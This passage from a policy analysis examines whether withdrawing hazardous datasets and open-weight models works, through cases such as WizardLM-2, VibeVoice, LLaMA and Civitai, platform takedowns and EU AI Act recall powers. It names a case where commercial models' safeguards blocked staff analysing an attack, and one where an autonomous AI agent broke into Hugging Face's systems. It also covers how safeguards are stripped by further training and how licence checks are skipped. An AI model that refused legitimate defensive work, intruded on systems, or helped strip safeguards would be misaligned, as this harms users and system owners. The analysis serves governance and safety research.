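Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a report whenever they withdraw a dataset. In it, they would give their reasons, explain how they will restrict access and deal with derivatives, and set a timetable. They would also provide a way to appeal and state who may still see the data, for instance for research or as legal evidence. Conferences would require authors to confirm that they had not used withdrawn datasets. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, and a central register would show its status.

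Nobody seems to have tested whether this procedure reduces use. It also needs some changes for hazardous artifacts, because Luccioni and colleagues designed it mainly for datasets with ethical, legal or technical flaws. Advance notice gives users time to object but also lets misusers download the files before they are removed, so if the danger is serious, the creators should take the files down first and hear appeals afterwards. They should give a reason, since people may otherwise assume that the project ended, but it can be general. Luccioni and colleagues accept that creators may have to withhold details that could cause further harm, as security researchers do with software flaws.

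The withdrawal notice should stay at the original web address, where people following links from old papers will see it. Longjohn and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent page there with the original description and the reasons for withdrawal. If a cleaned version replaces the original at that address, the page should distinguish the two versions, so that models trained on the old data don't appear to have used the new data. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organizations publish the notice when the creators have moved on or lost interest.

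A safer replacement gives legitimate users a reason to switch. It works best when the dangerous part is small and can be separated from the rest, as in LAION-5B. Sometimes researchers can avoid the problem altogether, as with PASS, an image dataset that contains no people. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) credits the criticism of Tiny Images with inspiring PASS. A program like DeepNude can't have a safer version because its whole purpose is harmful.

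Finally, the creators should contact the maintainers of derivatives and, for code, the package registries and the owners of forks. This is much easier if they planned for it before release. Peng and colleagues suggest requiring permission for new kinds of derivatives, which would give the creators a list of people to contact. The registration that LAION now requires could provide a similar list of people who download the data. The creators should start with the most popular derivatives. For DukeMTMC, persuading the maintainers of two derivatives to take them down would probably have affected more researchers than deleting the original did.

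## Developers who withdrew model weights

In the best-documented cases of developers withdrawing model weights, other people quickly reposted the files, and some are still online. Nobody seems to have measured how much these withdrawals reduced use, although download figures for one model, Microsoft's VibeVoice, give some indication.

### What "irreversible" means

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state the common view in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." Casper and colleagues likewise write that open-weight models can "spread irreversibly".

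A developer that withdraws model weights can't disable the copies people already have, because weights are ordinary files that a computer can run without contacting the developer. The developer also can't make people switch to a corrected version, as the provider of a hosted model can. Someone who is exploiting a flaw in the old version has a reason to keep it.

Even if a release is irreversible, withdrawing the model may still stop some people who don't yet have a copy from getting one. Casper and colleagues themselves list withdrawing and replacing hazardous models among the ways to manage risk.

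### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models. The largest was a modified version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Within hours, Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face. The team apologized and said it had "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing, according to Android Authority. An employee quoted by The Information said Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication and tests whether it can do harmful things such as producing violent or disturbing content. Slashdot excerpted that report in *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

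Several people downloaded the model in those few hours and uploaded it again to the same two sites, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports. File size was not much of an obstacle. Mixtral-8x22B has about 141 billion parameters, so the weights take up roughly 280 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, and a one-gigabit connection can download that in under 40 minutes.

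Running a model that large is harder, since it takes several data-center processors, but people could use WizardLM-2 without owning any. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had added it just before Microsoft withdrew it and kept offering it afterwards. OctoAI listed it as an experimental model named "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching the service for the original name could have missed it.

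The family also included a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, which an ordinary computer can run once it is compressed. The security company Protect AI lists at least nine compressed versions from a single uploader, each marked "Never scanned". People who use such copies have to trust that a stranger hasn't tampered with them.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because of a missed test, and there is some evidence that the model would have done well on one. OctoAI had the testing company Vijil give it 9,900 prompts designed to provoke offensive output. Its average pass rate across nine categories was 98.3%, compared with 89.5% for the Mixtral model it was built from. A smaller Mistral model trained to follow instructions did about as well as WizardLM-2 in the individual categories. (OctoAI gives that model an overall score of 92.9%, but its nine category scores average 98.5%.)

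OctoAI was offering the model to customers, so it had an interest in a good result. The prompts also mostly tested for insults, profanity and the like, so they could not show whether the model would help somebody do something dangerous. Still, the people who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 had no particular reason to think it was hazardous. Some might have hesitated if Microsoft had announced a serious danger, so the case is better evidence of how fast copies can spread than of how people respond to a safety warning.

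Microsoft seems never to have re-released WizardLM-2. The WizardLM team moved to the Chinese company Tencent and had released a model there by May 2025, according to *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025).

### VibeVoice

VibeVoice turns a script into a spoken conversation of up to 90 minutes with up to four speakers. It can also imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The project's GitHub page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), dates the release to August 25, 2025. The weights of a larger version, called VibeVoice-Large or VibeVoice-7B, followed on August 26.

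On September 4, Microsoft deleted the larger version of VibeVoice from Hugging Face and the whole project from GitHub, according to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page of an unofficial backup. Another backup, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, gives the date as September 5. The larger version had been available for nine or ten days.

The GitHub page came back on September 5 without the code. Microsoft said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no details. The model's terms prohibited imitating a real person's voice without consent, among other uses, so impersonation is an obvious possibility.

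Microsoft said in its first statement, reproduced on PyPI, that it had disabled the project until it was confident "that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could meet that condition for a model that people run on their own machines. In its current statement, Microsoft drops the condition and says only that it has removed the text-to-speech code. In September 2026, GitCode's copy of Microsoft's documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, still marked the larger version's weights "Disabled".

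Copies were already online by the time Microsoft explained itself. A Hugging Face user called aoi-ot uploaded the larger version on September 4, and somebody else published a two-day-old copy of the code the same day. A third person got the weights from Microsoft's page on the Chinese site ModelScope, according to Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B*. Other users then made further copies from these, including one titled "Thanks to @aoi-ot for HF reupload" on Hugging Face.

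In some ways the withdrawn version is easier to use now than when Microsoft offered it. The original files are 17.6 GB and need about 18 GB of memory. cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF* offers compressed versions, and the recommended one is 5.8 GB and needs about 7 GB of memory, which many home computers have. Microsoft had not published its training code when it withdrew the project, but by August 2026 Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* offered the model in a form that works with a standard software library, with instructions for imitating voices and training the model further. People without suitable hardware can use a version of VibeVoice on a commercial service for about $0.10 a run, according to Replicate's *microsoft/vibevoice*, which had recorded 770 runs by April 2026.

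The table compares downloads of some of the copies with downloads of the models that Microsoft still offers. The figures for the official models come from Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face.

| Model and source | Date of count | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn larger version, main copy by aoi-ot | September 2025 | 18,200 in about 8 days |
| Withdrawn larger version, second copy by aoi-ot | September 2025 | 1,410 in about 8 days |
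| Smaller text-to-speech version, copy by aoi-ot | September 2025 | 278 in about 7 days |
| Withdrawn larger version, compressed by cstr | May 2026 | 1,890 in a month |
| Smaller text-to-speech version, from Microsoft | July 2026 | 35,100 in a month |
| VibeVoice-Realtime, from Microsoft | July 2026 | 649,000 in a month |
| VibeVoice-ASR (speech to text), from Microsoft | July 2026 | 701,000 in a month |

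aoi-ot had uploaded both versions, but Microsoft had withdrawn only the larger one. The copy of the smaller version, which people could still get from Microsoft, had 278 downloads, while the main copy of the larger one had 18,200. Most of those 18,200 downloads therefore probably came from people who would otherwise have gone to Microsoft's page. In the first week, at least, a great many people who wanted the withdrawn model found it.

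That still doesn't give us q, the share of would-be users who found another copy. To calculate it, we would need to know how many people would have downloaded the model from Microsoft in the same week, and there seems to be no public record of official downloads even from before the withdrawal. We can't use the count for cstr's copy to judge whether interest later fell, because it covers a different upload. It may also include people who wanted that copy because it can transcribe speech too.

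The withdrawal was also partial, because Microsoft left the weights of the smaller text-to-speech version on Hugging Face. That version can also imitate voices from recordings, and AEmotion Studio describes the larger version's speech as only marginally better. Anyone who wanted to impersonate somebody could combine those weights with the backed-up code. Recalling every copy of the larger version would therefore have done little to prevent impersonation.

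Microsoft's next text-to-speech model may have done more to reduce demand for the withdrawn one. VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025, comes with 25 preset voices, and Microsoft has not published the component needed to create new ones, according to AEmotion Studio. By July 2026, it had about 18 times as many monthly downloads as the smaller original version. Its speed and small size probably explain much of its popularity, but it also gives people who only want a synthetic voice a reason not to look for the withdrawn model.

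### Two unexplained removals in 2026

Microsoft removed at least two more open-weight models, both image generators, from Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It seems to have given no public reason, so these may not have been safety recalls. The removals still show how people now keep withdrawn models available.

Microsoft released Mage-Flow on July 22, according to the project's news page (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, from the anonymous news digest Daily News, reports that the official weights were gone about a week later. Comfy-Org, a popular redistributor, had already repackaged the model in a 58.8 GB collection, *Mage-Flow*. People who use a repackaged version like this might not notice that the original is gone.

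Another user, M-vdBerg, re-uploaded a copy, *Mage-Flow*, that its page describes as unmodified. But the page still has a placeholder where the official version number should be, which makes the claim harder to check. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of this copy, but it does track those of OsGo's copy, also called *Mage-Flow*, which had only seven in a month in September 2026. Interest may have faded, or people may have been using other copies, and there is no way to tell which from the public figures.

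The other model was Lens-Turbo. SceneWorks' *Lens-Turbo* explains that a software developer rebuilt it from parts after Microsoft removed it. The component that interprets the user's request was an unchanged OpenAI model, and the one that produces the final image came from FLUX.2, another company's model. Both were still available from their makers. Microsoft had made only the middle component, and Comfy-Org had a copy of it. A developer that builds a model partly from other companies' components can withdraw only its own part.

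Microsoft had released all the models in these two cases, as well as VibeVoice, under the MIT license, which lets anyone redistribute them. The re-uploaders argue that deleting the official page doesn't cancel permission that people already have. The one who took VibeVoice from ModelScope invited any rights holder who disagreed to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint, while M-vdBerg offers to take the Mage-Flow copy down if a rights holder asks. A developer can easily ask for a copy to be removed, even when it has no legal way to require it.

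### LLaMA and GPT-4chan

Meta had a stronger legal position when its language model LLaMA leaked. In February 2023, it announced LLaMA and began giving the weights to approved researchers under a license that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

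Meta sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face over the first LLaMA models, but could not stop people from sharing the weights by torrent. The full set of four models took up more than 200 GB, but the smallest needed only about 4 GB once compressed. By mid-March, volunteers had written software that ran it on a laptop. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. The notices may have reduced casual use of the first LLaMA for a few months, but after July few people had a reason to look for it.

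In an older and smaller case, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan in June 2022, a language model he had trained to imitate posts from 4chan's politics board, many of them racist. Within days, Hugging Face disabled downloads from his page, but copies remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive. Kilcher had made the model by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a public collection of posts, so someone who couldn't find a copy could have made something similar without training a model from scratch.

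### What the withdrawals achieved

The withdrawals probably stopped some casual users. Someone who follows a link in an article and finds the page missing may well try another model. Hugging Face's search results can include copies, but with unfamiliar names and no sign of who made them. There is no good estimate of how many people gave up in any of these cases.

A withdrawal also ends official support. Volunteers kept VibeVoice working and added features because enough people wanted it, but an obscure model may stop working with current software if nobody updates it. That deters ordinary users more than skilled misusers, who can fix the software themselves or keep an old version.

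The withdrawals were a weaker signal to responsible organizations than they could have been. OctoAI knew why Microsoft had withdrawn WizardLM-2, and responded by arranging its own tests while continuing to offer the model. If Microsoft had said that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, OctoAI might have removed it. In its statement about VibeVoice, Microsoft did mention misuse, but it didn't ask people to delete their copies or stop sharing them.

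These cases probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is. They are well known partly because people copied the models, and journalists have little reason to write about a withdrawn model that nobody re-uploaded. Most of the cases involve Microsoft, whose releases attract a lot of attention. A little-known laboratory that withdraws a model after an hour might regain nearly complete control of it, but without public copies, the case would probably go unnoticed.

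### Technical means of revoking weights

Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable any safeguard that is external to the model. This makes it hard for a developer to build in an off switch. The simplest would be a license key, which a program would check with the developer's server before running the model, but a user can edit the program to skip the check. Encrypting the weights helps only a little, because the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and somebody who controls the computer can then copy them.

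The safeguards described for VibeVoice have the same weakness. They include a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a log of users' requests, and AEmotion Studio says all are built into the weights. That cannot be true of the log, because a file on someone's own computer doesn't give Microsoft a record of their requests. If software adds the disclaimer or the watermark, users can remove that software too.

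To keep the power to revoke a model, a developer has to hold back something that users need. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways of doing this:

- **Hardware locking** ties the model to particular secure hardware. If that hardware is sound, users never get a copy they can run elsewhere, but they need specialized equipment that many of them don't have.
- **Split deployment** puts some of the model's layers on the user's machine and keeps the others on the developer's server. The developer can revoke the model by switching off the server. However, the two machines have to communicate at every step of producing an answer, which slows the model down. Attackers can also try to reconstruct the missing layers. This is easy when the hidden part is small, and nobody knows how much harder it gets with larger models.
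- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer publishes an encrypted model and keeps the only means of preparing inputs for it, so the model becomes useless if the developer stops providing that service. Existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and the larger version of VibeVoice has 9.3 billion.

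Users can't run the whole model independently with any of these methods, so Casper and colleagues don't count the methods as open-weight releases in the usual sense. They suggest using them as temporary steps before a full release. Once the developer publishes the ordinary weights, it can no longer shut the model off.

Developers can also try to make the copies less dangerous by training a model to resist the removal of its safeguards. But according to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have undone even the best of these defenses within several hundred steps of further training. Even if a model resisted thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to remove its safeguards.

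Leaving harmful material out of the training data works better than adding defenses later. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, it was ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining, though it can also weaken useful abilities. It doesn't help much if the user can supply the missing knowledge. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant document, such as a scientific paper. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who discovers the danger after releasing the weights.

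## Removal by hosting platforms

After a developer withdraws a model, copies that other people uploaded stay online until the uploaders or the hosting platform remove them. A platform can disable any copy on its own site, but it has to find the copy first. Finding it is easy when the file is identical to the original or has an obvious name, and hard when somebody has changed both the file and its name. Takedowns probably reduce casual use, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

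### From a report to a takedown

Hugging Face hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026 (Bouchaud and Semenzin, *Unmoderated by Design*, 2026), so its staff can't study each one. The company encourages users and authors to settle problems between themselves, and it promised in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) to intervene "only when necessary".

On Hugging Face, anyone can report a model from a menu on its page by choosing a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describing the problem. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. If a danger isn't obvious from the page, a public report reveals it to every visitor. Staff also act on private reports, which are safer for serious hazards.

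The staff then have to decide whether the model breaks the content policy. The policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The word "designed" makes the policy difficult to apply, because a model without safeguards may write malicious code on request even though nobody built it for that. The decision can therefore depend more on the model's name and description than on its abilities.

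GitHub has a broader rule for some harms, including sexual images of people made without their consent. It covers projects that "support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI for these purposes. GitHub's staff consider how the project is configured and marketed.

Hugging Face's staff can respond to a violation without deleting anything. They can ask the author for changes, keep the model out of rankings, add a warning tag, disable access or suspend the account, according to the policy text reproduced by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. In *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad, a member of Hugging Face's staff, describes a case where a private report led the staff to disable a Space, a web page where visitors can run a model in their browser. The owners could still edit it, and no-mad offered to restore it once they had removed the offending pictures or added safeguards.

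Gating is a milder restriction: the files stay on the site, but users have to accept conditions or give information about themselves before downloading them. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* shows how a page's author can write the conditions and ask for details such as the user's company, country and intended use. A gate can deter casual users and leave a record of who obtained the model. It offers little protection when the author who controls it is promoting the dangerous use.

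Developers can also send Hugging Face a copyright notice. If the notice meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face disables the copy and tells the uploader. If the uploader objects, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action before the copy can go back online. This could work for the first LLaMA models but not for VibeVoice, whose license lets anyone redistribute it.

### What a platform can match

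A platform that has removed one copy of a file can look for others by comparing file fingerprints. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Identical files give the same number, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. The platform can automatically find exact copies under any name and block new uploads of them.

Any change to a file defeats fingerprint matching, including the ordinary compression that lets a model run on a home computer. An unaltered re-upload of VibeVoice would match a list of Microsoft's original files, but the compressed versions would not. A platform can add each altered version's fingerprint to its list, but only after someone finds that version.

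The platform can also search names and descriptions, as 10a Labs did for its survey of models with their safeguards removed. Its searches of Hugging Face, based largely on 55 keywords, found 17,727 candidates, and a language model then rejected about 30% of them as irrelevant. A platform that automatically deleted every result would have removed more than 5,000 pages by mistake.

Searching by name works as well as it does because most uploaders want people to find their models. An uploader can avoid the platform's searches by using an uninformative name, but then most users won't find the model either. Platforms can't easily trace related models instead, because most model pages don't list the model from which theirs was derived.

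A third approach is to test what a model does, which works whatever the file is called. Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, consider how to detect tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. A detector has to check that the person in the original photograph is still recognizable in the output, because explicit output alone may be legitimate. Such testing is practical for Spaces, which are already running. To test all its downloadable models this way, Hugging Face would have to run millions of them, some of which need several data-center processors.

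### The accounts that repackage models

The people who remove a model's safeguards are mostly different from those who spread the modified version. 10a Labs reported in September 2026 that, between January 2024 and early March 2026, at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts published models with their safeguards removed and at least 1,011 published compressed copies of such models. Only 24% of the first group also published compressed copies, and most of that group had published a single model. There were 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original, and three accounts made 52% of them. The largest of the three takes requests from users and automates much of the work.

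10a Labs argues that removing original models does little to reduce availability, because compressed copies stay up under other accounts, in other formats and in other libraries, such as Ollama's. It says supply is most concentrated among the redistributors, so action against a few of their accounts would affect the most copies.

The table applies the study's counts to several possible removals. The percentages are shares of all 11,635 originals and compressed copies.

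| Removed from Hugging Face | Pages removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Every original, from all producers | 3,471 | 30% |
| Originals from the 22 most prolific producers | about 1,080 | 9% |
| Compressed copies from the three largest redistributors | 4,205 | 36% |
| Compressed copies from the second-largest redistributor alone | 936 | 8% |

Removing the compressed copies posted by three accounts would take down more pages than removing every original. But the study counts pages, and several pages can offer the same model. If other accounts had also compressed most of the models those three posted, most would still be available in a convenient form.

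The number of compressed redistributions per original also varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800, or more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. Some originals may have none, and removing one of those could take down the only public copy. The claim that removing originals does little is therefore too broad to cover obscure models.

After 10a Labs collected its survey data, the second-largest redistributor's profile disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed models it had published. 10a Labs asserts that downstream copies persist, but it doesn't count how many of the 936 models were still available or compare downloads or use before and after the removal.

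The study therefore hasn't shown that removing a large redistributor reduces use. If nearly all 936 models did remain available, losing the second-largest supplier made little difference, which is evidence against a bottleneck. Anyone with the original list could check how many of the models still have a compressed copy and whether downloads of the surviving copies rose.

If a platform removed the three accounts but left the originals, new redistributors would probably also replace them, because the work relies on public pages and is easy to automate. Production of new originals rose from about 89 models a month to about 338 after the release of a tool that automates the removal of safeguards. A platform that reviews reports one at a time will struggle to keep up.

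The data on applications suggest that removing a model family from Ollama may limit its use more than removing any single account from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30% of the public projects in the survey, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's availability by default in Ollama's library. If Ollama removed the family, new users of many of those projects would presumably get an error until the developers changed the code. That might reduce casual use more than removing several thousand rarely used pages, though nobody has tested this either.

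Closing a whole account can also remove a lot of harmless material. The third-largest redistributor had more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of them as compressed models without safeguards. For an account like that, a platform would do better to remove individual models instead.

10a Labs acknowledges several limits of its survey. The survey didn't cover the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, private collections or direct downloads, so the three accounts' share of the worldwide supply could be much smaller than 52%. A language model classified every page in a single pass, and no person checked a sample to measure its accuracy. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the survey probably missed some applications, especially non-English ones.

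The label "uncensored" is also an imperfect guide to danger. In an earlier study that 10a Labs cites, models described this way complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so some of them still refused fairly often.

### Civitai's ban and the hidden copies

In May 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, announced a ban on models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. Payment companies had pressured it because people were using such models to make pornography of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models.

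Users had started saving the models earlier that month, when Civitai indicated that it would have to change its rules. They stepped up their efforts after the announcement, which gave uploaders a short period before the deletions. By July 2025, when 404 Media investigated, people had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Some used software that transferred them in batches.

Most visitors to Hugging Face would never have noticed the copies of deleted models, which had names like "Test model" and did not appear in searches for a celebrity's name. To find them, users had to know about a separate website where they could look up a deleted model and get its new address. 404 Media's reporter found the copies with the help of a list of deleted models compiled by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich.

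How much the ban and the hiding reduced use depends on two unknown numbers. Let f be the share of the deleted models' former use that went to models somebody re-uploaded, and let s be the share of those models' would-be users who find the hidden copies. The use that survives through Hugging Face is then

f × s

Only about a tenth of the deleted models had turned up there, but they may have accounted for well over a tenth of the former use, since the archivists probably saved popular models first. As a hypothetical example, if the re-uploaded models had accounted for half of the former use and one person in five found the index, 10% of the use would continue by this route. If the archivists had saved every model but only one person in five could find them, use would still have fallen by 80%.

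The value of s is unknown. The archivists' chat channel had hundreds of members, but people could use the index without joining. Former Civitai regulars were also more likely to hear about the index than someone who had just become interested. There seem to be no published figures comparing downloads of the hidden copies with earlier downloads from Civitai, but it is reasonable to think that hiding the models reduced casual use a lot and use by committed people much less. The total effect would be smaller if people turned to other sites or made new models of the same celebrities.

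Hugging Face could have found every unaltered copy, despite the hidden names, by comparing its files with the researchers' list, which included the SHA-256 fingerprint of each deleted model. An altered file would not have matched, but archivists generally want faithful copies. Hugging Face's policy banned sexual content created without consent but didn't explicitly ban models of real people, so the staff would still have had to decide which matches to remove. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions about its plans.

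Sending a platform links to specific models can get some of them removed. After Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* drew attention to models of celebrities and its reporters sent Hugging Face the links, the company removed some of the models but not all.

### Hugging Face in 2026

More recent criticism has concentrated on Spaces, which matter because people can use them without a powerful computer or technical skill. In June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin, of the nonprofit AI Forensics, tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress her, and seven of the nine complied. They also had a language model review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the results for prohibited content, and none checked users'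 requests.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error message. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture. The percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the requests and only some were checked by hand.

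Removing a Space can work much better than removing weights because, as with any hosted model, its users have no copy to keep using. But when there are many similar tools, removing one may do little more than send its users to another, so a platform would have to remove or restrict most of them.

In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how many Spaces and other tools it had identified as capable of making such images, and how many it had removed. Her letter (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cites reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards. The company had also reportedly argued that it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have published the numbers. Even if it is right about filtering, it could test the most popular Spaces from time to time, much as the researchers did.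 *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

A second dispute concerns models for cyberattacks. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The version's name advertised that its safeguards had been removed for "offensive cyber" use. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models without safeguards, including another version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions to download that version, which by the uploader's account refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts still offered models explicitly marketed for attacks.

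Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others. It may have received a report about that one. The model's advertised purpose also made it an easy case under a policy about what a model is "designed" to do. But if the staff mostly judge models by their descriptions, an uploader can comply by renaming a model without changing its weights. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. With so many close substitutes, removing one model can hardly have reduced misuse much, though it may have discouraged such open advertising.

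### Copies made before any removal

Some people are now copying models in case a platform removes them. Park (2026), writing on a forum for Korean users of the AI software PyTorch, examined one members-only torrent archive. On November 30, 2026, its public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of which were models with their refusals removed. All the originals were still freely available on Hugging Face the next day.

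Members earn credit for sharing files, and four times as much when theirs is the only live copy. This gives them a reason to keep unpopular models available, which ordinary torrents often fail to do. The operators accept only files that exactly match a public Hugging Face page. The catalogue records enough information for others to reconnect the people sharing a file if the site closes.

Exact copies would be easy to recognize by their fingerprints, but no central platform holds the files, so nobody can run the check and delete them. A takedown on Hugging Face would not affect the members' copies.

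For now, an archive like this probably has little effect on how many people can get a model. Its 33 entries are few compared with the thousands of such models on Hugging Face. People have to apply or be invited to join, and non-members would struggle to download anything. Park could not confirm that members were sharing all the files. The archive mainly helps determined people, who were already the least likely to give up after a takedown. It could matter more if large platforms started systematically removing these models, because members could then upload them again elsewhere.

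### Whether removing these models is worthwhile

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such models were "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering finished models to everybody. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, according to a Taiwanese summary of the dispute by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

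Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, replies that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine" and that most demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use these models to investigate flaws.

10a Labs' survey doesn't settle who is right about demand, because it classed every application that wasn't explicitly malicious as ambiguous, meaning that people could use it for harmless or harmful purposes.

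Hugging Face has itself had trouble with safeguards that block defensive work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems in July 2026. When staff asked commercial models to help analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 instead (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). This is a good argument for letting defenders have capable open models, but a weaker one for hosting versions without any safeguards, since there is no indication that Hugging Face needed such a version.

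Woodward's gap is the best reason to expect takedowns to do some good, because they mostly stop people who would not remove a model's safeguards themselves. Automation has narrowed the gap. The number of accounts producing models without safeguards grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055 within a few months of the new tool's release. But automation also weakens the case for hosting these models. Security professionals who need one can produce it themselves, so takedowns now hurt defenders less.

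Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work made it easier to remove safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Arditi would like a middle ground between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, according to 何. A platform could move toward this by gating the models and approving security researchers itself, instead of letting the uploader set the conditions. It would have to apply the same rule to similar models and their compressed copies, or people would download those instead.

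## Laws and orders that require a recall

Regulators can order a company to stop supplying a dangerous AI model and fine it if it refuses. The EU has broad powers to do this, though it doesn't seem to have used them for a recall yet. US regulators have made several companies delete models, but for mishandling personal data rather than because the models had dangerous uses. Legal orders can also bind businesses that would ignore a developer's request, but someone who already has the weights can still run them if they are willing to break the law.

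### What the EU AI Act means by recall

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes recall from withdrawal. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it. Deleting a download page would be a withdrawal, and cutting off existing customers would be a recall.

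Both definitions define a measure by its aim. A provider (roughly, the company that developed the system and supplies it under its own name) could therefore argue that a serious attempt counts as a recall even if some copies survive. The definition of recall also covers only systems supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy seems to fall outside it.

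Four parts of the Act are relevant to recalls. The fines are maximums, and for large companies the higher of the two figures applies.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | Applies from | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to correct faults (Article 20) | High-risk AI systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Powers over AI systems (Articles 75 to 75c) | Mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% for most breaches, plus daily penalties |
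| Power to request measures (Article 93) | General-purpose AI models | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on nudification and child abuse systems (Article 5) | AI systems that make such material | December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

Only the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 20* requires a provider to act without waiting for a regulator. A provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the system's distributors and deployers. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July 2026, postponed this duty. Most systems already on the market when the duty takes effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

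For a model like VibeVoice or Llama, the relevant power is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. The European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101*. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could exceed a small laboratory's annual income.

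The July amendment also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, order the withdrawal or recall of certain finished products, such as a chatbot that runs on its provider's own model. If the provider disobeys, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers are probably enough for a hosted product, because the provider can comply by blocking access from the EU.

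### What a developer could do about downloaded weights

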